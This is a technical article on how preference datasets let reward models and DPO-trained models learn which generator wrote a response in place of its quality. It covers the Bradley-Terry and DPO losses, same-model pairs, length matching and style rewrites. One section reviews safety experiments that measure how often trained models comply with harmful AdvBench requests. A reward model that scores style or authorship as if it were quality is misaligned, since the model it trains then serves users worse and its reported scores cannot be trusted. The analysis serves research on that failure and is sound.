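# Removing source-model cues from preference data: same-model pairs, length matching and common-style rewrites

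## Preference pairs and how the author of a response becomes a clue

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labeled chosen (the better) and the other rejected. Developers collect tens of thousands of these pairs and train language models on them late in development, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one. In many datasets, the two responses come from different language models. If one of those models usually writes the better answer, a learner can get most of the labels right by recognizing which model wrote each response, without learning much about quality.

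### How people collect and label pairs

The AI company Anthropic collected its HH-RLHF dataset using the usual procedure, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers held open-ended text conversations with a language model and saw two candidate responses at each of the model's turns. For the helpfulness data, they picked the more helpful and honest response, and the conversation continued from there. For the red-teaming data, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response, which becomes the rejected response when the aim is a harmless assistant. The team kept a comparison only if the worker had expressed more than the weakest available preference.

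Labels collected this way are noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. A clue about authorship therefore only has to predict the labels about that well to rival response quality as a signal.

In many newer datasets, the labeler is a strong language model or an existing reward model rather than a person.

### From pairs to a score

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers typically build one by taking a language model and adding a final layer that outputs the score. To fit it they assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which ties the probability of a preference to a difference between two hidden scores:

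$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,a) - r^*(x,b)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $a$ and $b$ are the two responses, and $r^*$ is the unobserved score that supposedly drives the labeler's choices. The left side is the probability that the labeler prefers $a$ to $b$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training then adjusts the reward model $r_\phi$, whose parameters are $\phi$, to make the observed labels as likely as possible. That means minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss:

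$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. If the reward model gives both responses the same score, the pair contributes $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$ to the loss. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the implied probability is 0.88 and the pair contributes about 0.13.

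The formula uses only the size of the lead, so a lead that comes from a favorite opening word lowers the loss as much as an equally large lead that comes from correct facts.

In the classic recipe, developers next train a language model by reinforcement learning to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They started from the known solution to that penalized problem and rearranged it, which expresses the reward through the language model's own probabilities:

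$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In this expression $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the same model from before training. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the recipe penalizes drift, and $Z(x)$ is a normalizing term that depends on the prompt alone. Since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels when one subtracts their rewards. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the loss for Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO:

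$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta_\theta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}, \quad \Delta_{\text{ref}} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

$\Delta_\theta$ measures how much more probable the chosen response is than the rejected one under the model being trained, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ measures the same under the reference model. Subtracting $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ from $\Delta_\theta$ and multiplying by $\beta$ gives the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's.

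DPO uses the same loss but replaces the reward model's score with an implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is higher when training has made a response more probable than it was under the reference model. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger effect on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks incorrectly. A separate reward model that has learned to favor one generator's habits gives those habits high scores, while a DPO model with the same fault starts to write that way itself.

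### Three ways of sourcing the two responses

*DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) sorts common preference datasets by where the responses come from and how they are labeled. Developers mostly use three arrangements.

In a same-model pair, one generator writes both responses and a human or machine judge decides which is better. A public example is the base portion of HH-RLHF, which contains 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons, all from a single model with 52 billion parameters. Later portions include responses that a preference model chose from several samples (usually 16), and responses from a series of models trained with reinforcement learning, which Anthropic updated roughly weekly, often deploying several at once. The two responses in a pair from those portions may have different authors, so it matters which part of HH-RLHF a study used.

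Same-generator pairs are easy to confuse with on-policy pairs, which *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines as pairs generated by the model currently in training or a recent checkpoint of it. In a same-generator pair, one model writes both responses, but it can be any model. For *InCo-DPO* (2025), for instance, researchers trained a Mistral base model on pairs written entirely by the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

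The second arrangement keeps the judge but takes the responses from different models. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts, drew four models at random from a pool of 17 for each prompt, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 grade every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To keep style from revealing quality, they included several sizes of model from the same family, so that one style would appear in both good and bad answers. This precaution is sensible but incomplete, because only some families have that range. The Llama-based models run from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but Bard, Falcon and Pythia each have a single representative, so their styles are still tied to one level of ability. GPT-4 was also in the pool, so it graded some of its own responses.

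When one model writes better responses than another, authorship still predicts the label even if a judge chooses between them. Huang and Goyal built a preference dataset with one response per prompt from Gemma-2-9B-IT and one from Mistral-7B-Instruct, and used a reward model to choose between them. About 70% of the chosen responses came from Gemma, so a learner that only recognized Gemma's responses would get about 70% of the labels right.

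In the third arrangement, nobody judges the individual responses. The developer decides in advance that one model is stronger and always labels its response as chosen. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Intel's orca_dpo_pairs, where GPT-4 wrote every chosen response and a 13-billion-parameter Llama model wrote every rejected one. Authorship therefore predicts a fixed-source label perfectly, even on prompts where the weaker model gave the better answer.

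The practice is appealing because the labels cost nothing, and it is still in use. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model family, combined pairs judged by a GPT model with pairs from "delta learning", a heuristic that relies on the gap between a stronger and a weaker model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the original delta-learning recipe as Qwen3-32B chosen over Qwen3-0.6B. Both models are from the same family, which should narrow the stylistic gap between them but probably doesn't close it.

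### What gives a generator away

A generator's house style is its set of habits in wording, layout, tone and length. A source cue is any feature of a response that reveals its generator and that a learner can use in place of quality. Responses contain many source cues, most of which come from house style.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how recognizable each model's habits are. They collected responses to the same prompts from five 2024 chat models (versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) and trained a classifier to identify the source. It was right for 97.1% of responses it had not trained on, compared with 20% for guessing. With only the first token (a word or part of one), accuracy was about 50%. With all the text blanked out and only the formatting marks kept, it was 73.1%. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall"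 and put bold key points under headings, whereas Claude often used "according to" and "based on" and plainer lists.

An invented preference pair shows how such habits get confused with quality. The prompt is a question about how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk.

| Feature | Generator A's response (chosen) | Generator B's response (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Certainly! Here's a simple guide." | "Based on your question, boil it briefly." |
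| Layout | A heading and five numbered steps with bold first words | One plain paragraph |
| Length | 120 words | 25 words |
| Boiling time | 11 minutes | 4 minutes |

Response A deserves its label because of the last row, since four minutes leaves the yolk runny. But a reward model can use any row to tell the two responses apart. The boiling time helps with this one prompt, while "Certainly!" and the bold type recur on thousands of prompts about tax, poetry and Python. If generator A usually wins, learning A's habits lowers the loss across the whole dataset, while learning about eggs barely lowers it. If we swap only the two boiling times, a reward model that relies on the first three rows will still wrongly give A the higher score.

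Layout and length can be part of a response's quality on one prompt and only a sign of which model wrote it on another. Numbered steps may help a cook, and a longer answer may contain more true information. Length can also differ between two responses from the same model. In the unfiltered *Olmo 3* data, the chosen response was often the longer one, and the 80th percentile of the length difference was 538 tokens for the GPT-judged pairs and 564 for the delta-learning pairs.

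### The remedies and what each one risks

The most direct remedy is to draw both responses from one model, which leaves little to distinguish them by source. When Sun and colleagues used a classifier to tell apart samples that one model had produced under different sampling settings, its accuracy was at most 59.6%, against 50% for guessing. But two attempts by the same model tend to be about equally good, so the pairs may have less contrast in quality. The data also can't include any response better than that model can write.

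Developers can deliberately widen the contrast between the two responses in a pair by damaging the better response to make the worse one, or by telling the same model to answer badly. The rejected responses then contain only the flaws that someone thought to add, and adding them may itself leave a recognizable mark.

Other remedies work on existing mixed-generator pairs. Length matching selects or trims pairs until the chosen and rejected responses are about equally long. It addresses only one of many cues, and it can discard pairs in which the longer answer was better because it covered more. A common-style rewrite targets more cues by having one model put both responses into the same style of wording and layout. That model can add an error to the better response or fix one in the worse response, and either change shrinks the contrast or makes the label false. Rewording also may not remove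 the cue, since Sun and colleagues' classifier still reached 91.4% after another model had paraphrased every response.

Blinding annotators changes the labels but not the responses. Annotators who cannot see model names cannot favor a brand, and removing the formatting prevents them from choosing a response because they like bullet points. But the learner usually trains on the original text, which still contains every cue, and annotators who see stripped text will miss cases where the formatting made a response better.

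### Why DPO results may not carry over to reward models

Much of the evidence on these remedies concerns language models trained with DPO. Wang and colleagues varied which models the paired responses came from and tested how well the trained models resisted prompts designed to bypass their safety training. Huang and Goyal ran a similar comparison using chat benchmarks. Neither outcome measures how accurately a separate reward model ranks responses.

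When DPO works well on pairs the model wrote itself, the reason may be that the source cue is gone or that the text is on-policy, and therefore close to what the model already produces. A separate reward model doesn't generate text, so it has no exact counterpart to the on-policy advantage, though reward models also do better on responses that resemble their training data. An experiment that compares only self-written pairs with mixed pairs cannot separate the two effects in DPO.

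The two kinds of reward also generalize differently. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared them in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, using the same data, loss and starting models. A separate reward model computes its score from its internal representation of the whole response, so a training step on one pair raises the score of any new response whose representation is more similar to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. The implicit reward also depends on the specific tokens, so training can lower the score of a paraphrase of the chosen response because it uses different words.

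In their cleanest test, the researchers wrote four responses expressing agreement and four expressing disagreement, trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement, and then paraphrased the responses. The separate reward models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while the implicit ones ranked about 2% correctly, far below chance. That is an extreme case with very few distinct responses, and the gap is smaller on ordinary preference data. When the subject changed, for example from chat to mathematics or code, implicit rewards did as well or better. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, reported an average accuracy loss of 3% and a maximum of 7% across five settings where the test data differed from the training data.

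Pet phrases that reveal the source model may well hurt DPO more than they hurt a separate reward model, so DPO experiments could overstate the damage. I would not extend this to tone, length or layout.

The internal representation of a response very likely encodes those too, so a score computed from it can depend on them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) raises this worry about separate reward models and reports that leading ones are about as sensitive to the style of particular generators as an older, weaker one.

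## What the mathematics says each remedy can remove

A reward model with only two terms is enough to work out what each remedy does to a source cue. Suppose the score of a response is

$$r(x,y) = a\,q(x,y) + b\,s(y)$$

where $q$ is the quality of the response and $s$ is 1 if generator A wrote it and 0 if generator B did. Training sets the weights $a$ and $b$. In a model that scores quality alone, $b$ is zero. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between the chosen and the rejected score:

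$$\Delta r = a\,(q_w - q_l) + b\,(s_w - s_l)$$

Training is then logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it. A pair can affect $b$ only if its two responses come from different models.

### What mixed-generator pairs teach

Suppose A wins 70% of the mixed-generator pairs, about the share that Gemma won in Huang and Goyal's dataset. A model that ignores quality ($a = 0$) has the loss

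$$\mathcal{L}(b) = -0.7\log\sigma(b) - 0.3\log\sigma(-b)$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(b) - 0.7$, which is zero at $b = \ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. At that point, the model ranks 70% of pairs correctly and has a loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for guessing, but it has learned nothing about what makes an answer good. It does have to recognize the source model from the text, which Sun and colleagues showed is easy.

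If the model could measure quality exactly, and the labels depended on nothing else, the same pairs would drive $b$ to zero, because the source adds no predictive information once quality is known. But quality is hard to measure, so suppose the model can identify the better answer in half the pairs and has no quality signal in the other half, with A winning 70% of each. The first half makes $a$ large, after which those pairs add almost nothing to the loss and barely affect $b$. The second half then sets $b$ to 0.85 again. The source weight therefore acts as a proxy for the quality differences the model cannot yet detect, and we should expect it to matter most on difficult prompts.

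With fixed-source labels, A wins every pair and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-b})$, which keeps falling as $b$ rises, from 0.13 at $b = 2$ to 0.007 at $b = 5$. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved more generally, in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, that when a linear model can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent makes its weights grow like the logarithm of the number of steps while the loss falls toward zero.

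Their theorem also gives the direction in which the weights grow. If A and B each wrote the better answer on at least one prompt, $a$ settles at a finite value while $b$ keeps growing, so quality accounts for a shrinking share of the score. Real training stops long before this limit but moves toward it from the start.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the linear form. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, considered chosen and rejected responses drawn independently from two distributions, $p_+$ and $p_-$. They showed that the best possible Bradley-Terry score is

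$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

With fixed-source labels, $p_+$ is the distribution of A's text and $p_-$ is the distribution of B's. The ideal reward model is therefore a detector that scores a text by how much more likely A is than B to have written it, and more data only makes that detector more accurate.

*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of ratio to DPO when the reference model wrote the chosen responses. Setting DPO's implicit reward equal to the ratio above gives a trained model proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(p_A/p_B)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of a response twice as probable under A as under B would grow by a factor of about 1,000 relative to that of a response equally probable under both. DPO runs don't reach that optimum, but the exponent shows how strongly the loss rewards imitating A.

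### Why the source term cancels in same-generator pairs

When one model writes both responses, $s_w - s_l = 0$ and the source term drops out of the loss. The gradient for $b$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = -\,\sigma(-\Delta r)\,(s_w - s_l) = 0$$

Training therefore leaves $b$ at its starting value, so it neither teaches the model to favor A nor corrects a model that already does. If that value is 0.5, the trained model still predicts that an answer from A will beat an equally good one from B 62% of the time. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same generator cannot reveal this bias, because that accuracy is the same whether $b$ is 0 or 50.

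In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this for a two-layer linear network. They showed that gradient updates change the network's internal features only along directions present in the training inputs and leave the rest unchanged from pretraining.

Real reward models do seem to retain biases from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model with identical data and settings. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement, and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed only early in training. Closing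 it took roughly 100,000 pairs from another dataset, and a similar gap between Qwen and the other two remained even then. This evidence is indirect because it concerns biases about values, not generators. But ordinary preference data can counteract such a bias, whereas same-generator pairs put no pressure on $b$.

Same-model pairs do not identify $b$, meaning that many values fit them equally well. Adding any constant to the score of every response by A leaves the loss unchanged. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) gives the standard condition for avoiding this, which is that a chain of comparisons must connect all the items. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point about reward models with the example of a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code. Such a dataset does not determine whether a given poem should score higher than a given program.

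A neural reward model transfers what it learns about A's responses to B's because it scores both from shared features, but the training pairs don't test whether it transfers correctly. Pukdee and colleagues measured how well the comparisons in four real datasets covered those in an UltraFeedback test set, and trained a linear reward model on 10,000 pairs from each. Their results fit the theory only loosely. HH-RLHF had much lower coverage than SHP, a dataset of ranked forum answers, and the model trained on it reached 74% accuracy, compared with 78% for SHP. UltraFeedback's own training pairs covered the test set less well than SHP's, but the model trained on them reached 82%, which the researchers attribute to larger reward differences within the pairs.

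### How style gets back in

Authorship is constant within a same-generator pair, but style is not. Two samples from one model can differ in length, layout and tone nearly as much as samples from two models. Huang and Goyal counted the token edits needed to turn one response of a pair into the other. The average was 542 for Gemma-Mistral pairs, 370 when Gemma wrote both and 526 when Mistral wrote both. (They had picked the same-generator pairs for a large gap in reward, which may have raised the last two figures.)

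Any of these differences can correlate with the label. To include length, the example needs a third term, $c\,\ell$, where $\ell$ is length in hundreds of words. If one of A's two answers is always 100 words longer and the longer one wins 60% of the time, a model that uses only length fits $c = \ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$.

In the boiled-egg example, A's answer has 120 words and B's has 25. Under the model, length alone puts A's answer ahead by 0.39, although no training pair compared A with B. Training on same-generator pairs removes the label "written by A" but can still produce a preference for A's distinctive habits, provided those habits vary among A's own answers and the better answers show more of them. A habit that never varies, such as opening every answer with "Certainly!", cancels completely, as $s$ does.

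### Pooling, balancing and rewriting

The value of $b$ after training depends on how the data are designed and how well the model can detect quality. The table gives $b$ for two extreme cases, assuming that the labels depend only on quality.

| Training pairs | $b$ if the model cannot see quality | $b$ if it measures quality exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, A wins 70% | 0.85 | 0 |
| Mixed, A always labeled better | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
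| One generator | Keeps its starting value | Keeps its starting value |
| Same-generator pairs pooled over many generators | Keeps its starting value | Keeps its starting value |
| Mixed, balanced so that A wins 50% | 0 | −0.85 |
| Mixed and rewritten, with A still recognizable in 90% of pairs | 0.66 | 0, if quality survives |

Pooling means training on same-generator pairs from many models together. Each generator has its own constant, which cancels. Epidemiologists rely on the same cancellation when they match patients with similar healthy people, and *Sparse conditional logistic regression for analyzing large-scale matched data from epidemiological studies* describes how the constant for each matched group drops out of the likelihood.

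Pooling generators is no better than using one for $b$, but it improves what the model learns about quality. If A's correct answers contain more bold type, a model trained only on A's pairs can use bold type as a shortcut on all of them. With twenty generators, that shortcut helps only where the same correlation holds, so training more strongly favors features that mark good answers from every generator. Pooling does not remove a bias that most generators share, such as a tendency for longer answers to win.

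Pooled pairs can also still teach a model to treat a feature differently depending on the source, for example by rewarding bold type in A's answers but not in B's. *Selecting Controls for Assessing Interaction in Nested Case-control Studies* similarly explains that after matching people on an exposure, such as radiation, researchers can't estimate that exposure's own effect but can still estimate how it changes the effects of other factors.

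Balancing keeps the mixed pairs but discards some of A's wins. If A won 700 pairs and B won 300, balancing would keep 300 wins for each. Authorship alone then no longer predicts which response wins, and the loss pushes $b$ toward zero from any starting value, which training on same-generator pairs cannot do.

However, A may have won 70% because its answers were better. *Ignoring Non-ignorable Missingness* gives the standard result that, when a sample is chosen by outcome, the constant in a logistic model shifts by the logarithm of the ratio between the two sampling rates. Here we keep three sevenths of A's wins and all of B's, so $b$ shifts by $\ln(3/7) \approx -0.85$. This is exactly the right correction for a model that relied entirely on authorship, but it penalizes A in a model that already measured quality perfectly, because the discarding leaves A with only 30% of the wins among pairs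 of equal quality.

A real model probably falls between these cases, so balancing should somewhat penalize the better generator. Wins can also be split evenly overall but unevenly within subjects. If A wins 80% of the coding pairs and 20% of the poetry pairs, a model that recognizes the subject can still use the source to predict the winner. Balancing is impossible for fixed-source labels, because B has no wins.

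Common-style rewrites change the text and leave the labels alone. Let $S$ be the source, $Y$ the original text and $Z$ the rewritten text. The data-processing inequality, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state for any function applied to data, gives

$$I(S;Z) \le I(S;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. It holds for rewriters that sample their wording at random too, as *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* notes. The condition, which *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) spells out, is that $Z$ depends on $S$ only through $Y$. A developer breaks it by telling the rewriter which response is the rejected one, or by using a different rewriter for each generator. Either can add a new cue.

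The same inequality holds for quality, so a rewrite cannot add information about the original answers' quality and may remove some, for instance by correcting B's boiling time.

The inequality sets an upper limit but doesn't show how far below it a rewrite will fall. In Sun and colleagues' five-way test, translating every response into Chinese left the classifier 91.8% accurate. Summarizing each response in a paragraph lowered accuracy to 58.1%, still far above chance, but a summary also drops detail that may have made one answer better. The last row of the table shows that partial removal can help little. If a model can still identify A's response in 90% of pairs, choosing the response it attributes to A gives the right label in 66% of all pairs, down from 70%.

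A developer should not try to remove all source information, because differences in quality also reveal the source. If model A writes the better answer in 70% of pairs, anyone who can tell which answer is better can identify its source 70% of the time by always guessing A. A rewrite that reduces this accuracy to 50% must have hidden some of the difference in quality.

Mutual information also does not account for how hard a cue is to find. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which in principle contains everything the plain text does but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Their measure counts only the information a limited learner can use, so by that measure processing can create information. Processing could help a reward model, since the boiling time is easier to notice once both egg answers have the same layout, but it could equally make a faint trace of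 the source easier to learn.

### Where the linear example breaks down

A real network is not given the variable $s$ and has to infer the source from many features of the text. Most of these features also vary among texts from the same generator, so same-generator pairs can move the effective $b$ in either direction. The source preference also may not behave like a single weight. *One Bias After Another* reports that removing one linear direction from a reward model's internal representation could reduce its length bias, but that this method did not work well for its sensitivity to particular models' styles.

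In the example, learning $a$ leaves $b$ untouched, but the parts of a real network share parameters, so an update that improves the scoring of A's answers also changes how the network represents B's. Kumar and colleagues found that such changes can reduce accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. On ten image-recognition datasets, training the whole network was 2 percentage points more accurate than training only the last layer when the test images resembled the training images, and 7 points less accurate when they did not. The features had changed more for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones, and the last layer had adapted to the changed features. If reward models behave the same way, training on one generator could make scores for other generators' responses worse, as well as leaving them untested.

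The score formula of Pukdee and colleagues assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently of each other for each prompt. This assumption fits fixed-source pairs well but fails when a developer makes one response by editing the other. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model itself may then describe the data poorly.

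## Safety training experiments with one generator or several

Wang and colleagues trained the same six models on seven versions of a safety preference dataset. The versions used the same prompts but differed in where the responses came from and how they were labeled. Models trained on pairs of their own responses complied with the fewest harmful requests, and models trained to prefer another source's responses over their own complied with far more. The worst-performing versions also used fixed-source labels, which weakens the evidence against mixing generators.

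### The seven arrangements

The six base models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to train each model to reproduce 100,000 example responses, half from UltraFeedback and half from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of risky prompts with human safety labels. They then ran DPO on 10,000 pairs, using the same 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts each time.

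For the self-generated pairs, the model in training wrote several responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. Two pooled arrangements chose pairs the same way, but one used responses from all six models, and the other used responses from those six plus GPT-4o and four larger open models.

Three more arrangements used fixed-source labels. The trained model's own response was always rejected, and the chosen response came from GPT-4o, a larger model, or the human-preferred responses in SafeRLHF. The seventh arrangement used the original human-labeled pairs.

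To measure safety, the researchers gave each trained model the first 100 prompts of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and had GPT-4o grade the responses from 1 (least harmful) to 5. The attack success rate is the share of responses graded 5. This rate seems to measure ordinary refusal more than resistance to clever attacks. The paper calls AdvBench a jailbreaking test, but the example it prints is a plain request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities.

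| Training pairs | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B v0.1 | Mistral-7B v0.3 | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-generated | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Pool of all 11 models | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Pool of 6 similar-sized models | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Human-labeled | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
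| Larger model over self | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o over self | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Human-chosen over self | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Self-generated pairs gave the lowest rate for every model, and the three fixed-source arrangements gave the three highest. A repeat with 10,000 prompts from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF also favored self-generated pairs.

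The poor result for GPT-4o's responses is surprising, since *What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes that DPO performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses. Favoritism by the judge can't explain the result, because GPT-4o did the grading and any bias toward its own style should have helped the models trained to imitate it.

### How much of the gap comes from the labels

The human-labeled pairs and the "human-chosen over self" pairs have the same prompts and chosen responses and differ only in the rejected response. Replacing the rejected response with the trained model's own response raised the average attack success rate from 0.26 to 0.57.

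That replacement widens the stylistic gap within each pair, but it also changes what the label means. A person had compared the two responses in each original pair, whereas in the new pairs the trained model's response is automatically labeled as worse, even when it is a good refusal. The model had just been fine-tuned on 50,000 safety examples, so it presumably wrote some good refusals, and DPO would then have made them less likely. This could make a model less safe even if it learned no source cues.

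Wang and colleagues do not report how often the rejected response was the safer one. They describe variants in which a reward model chooses between the trained model's response and one from GPT-4o or a larger model, but the full results table has no rows for these variants. Those results would have helped separate the effect of bad labels from the effect of mixed sources. The table also has no scores from before DPO, so it doesn't show whether the fixed-source pairs undid earlier safety training or failed to add to it.

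The fairest comparison is between self-generated and pooled pairs, because a reward model labeled both. The average rates are 0.14 for self-generated pairs, 0.22 for the pool of eleven models and 0.28 for the pool of six. The pools are therefore 8 to 14 points worse than self-generated pairs, while the fixed-source arrangements are about 40 points worse.

Self-generated pairs led the pool of eleven by 15 and 14 points for the two Llama models, 10 for Qwen2.5, and 2 or 3 for the other three. With 100 test prompts, chance could readily produce any one of these gaps except the two for Llama. All six gaps favor self-generated pairs, though, so a real but modest advantage is likely.

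Source cues may not explain that advantage. The self-generated pairs were on-policy as well as from a single generator, and picking the best and worst of eleven models' responses also changes the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The harm did not grow with the number of generators, since the pool of six gave worse results than the pool of eleven for four of the six models. The source cue could be isolated by training Llama on pairs written entirely by Qwen and labeled by the same reward model, then comparing the result with pooled pairs, but the study did not include this comparison.

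### Other measures of the same models

An appendix gives a second, keyword-based attack success rate, which counts an attack as successful if the response lacks standard refusal phrases. By this measure, the pool of eleven models tied with self-generated pairs for Llama-3.1-8B and had a lower rate for the other five. For Mistral-7B v0.3, the rate was 0.12 with the pool and 0.68 with self-generated pairs.

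The keyword measure is almost certainly the worse of the two. For Mistral-7B v0.1 trained on human-labeled pairs, it counted 90% of responses as successful attacks, while GPT-4o gave the top harm grade to 4%. The keyword measure partly tests whether a model refuses in the usual words, which a model could learn from GPT-4o and the chat models in the larger pool. GPT-4o's average grades, which also count partly harmful answers, were better with self-generated pairs for all six models, though the averages for Mistral-7B v0.3 were close, at 1.30 and 1.32.

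The researchers trained separate models on UltraFeedback prompts, and average scores on five tests of knowledge and reasoning differed by at most about two points between arrangements, although some larger differences on individual tests offset each other. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Mistral-7B v0.3 scored 0.50 with GPT-4o's responses as chosen and 0.39 with self-generated pairs. On the knowledge test MMLU, it scored 0.37 with GPT-4o's responses and 0.43 with self-generated pairs. These tests can't show whether the damage is specific to safety, because they measure something quite different from how a model writes its answers.

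### Separability as a test for source cues

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the training loss. When the chosen response always came from GPT-4o, the loss dropped almost to zero within the first few training steps. With self-generated pairs, it fell slowly and stayed fairly high. A near-zero loss means the model ranks almost every pair correctly by a wide margin, which is suspicious when the model still complies with half of the harmful requests.

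They then trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. For GPT-4o over self, it scored nearly all chosen responses close to 1 and nearly all rejected ones close to 0. For self-generated pairs, the scores overlapped much more. Across all the models and arrangements, the safest models came from moderately separable data. Models trained on pairs that were very easy to separate had high attack success rates. Pairs that were very hard to separate did not give the best results either, perhaps because the two responses hardly differed in safety.

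High separability doesn't prove that a dataset contains source cues, because refusals are easy to tell from harmful answers whoever wrote them, and safety training is supposed to teach that difference. If one model wrote a clear refusal and a clearly harmful answer to every prompt, the dataset would be highly separable but contain no source cue. The most separable data in this study probably also had the worst labels, so the correlation between separability and attack success doesn't show that separability made the attacks more successful.

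Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, report a counterexample to this reading of training metrics, in which near-perfect training accuracy with no change in behavior occurred without any mixing of sources. They ran DPO on a Portuguese-language model with 1.7 billion parameters, using pairs in which the model itself had written both the refusal and the harmful answer. The model came to rank about 100% of the training pairs correctly, yet it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. This case was less extreme than the GPT-4o one, since the average reward margin of 1.03 implies a loss of roughly 0.3.

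A better test gives the classifier only features that should not matter. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how much one such feature reveals when the labels are fixed by source. Suppose a share $p_c$ of the chosen generator's responses contain a bulleted list, and a share $p_r$ of the rejected generator's responses do. A classifier picks the response with the list and guesses when both or neither has one. If the two models write independently, its accuracy is

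$$\text{Acc} = p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$$

The first term covers pairs in which only the chosen response has a list, and the bracketed term covers ties. If 80% of one model's responses and 20% of the other's have lists, the classifier is right 80% of the time. If a judge labels the pairs instead, and the first model wins 70% of them whether or not it used a list, accuracy falls to 62%.

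As with balancing, opposite gaps in coding and poetry can cancel out in the overall figure, so a developer has to run the test separately for each subject.

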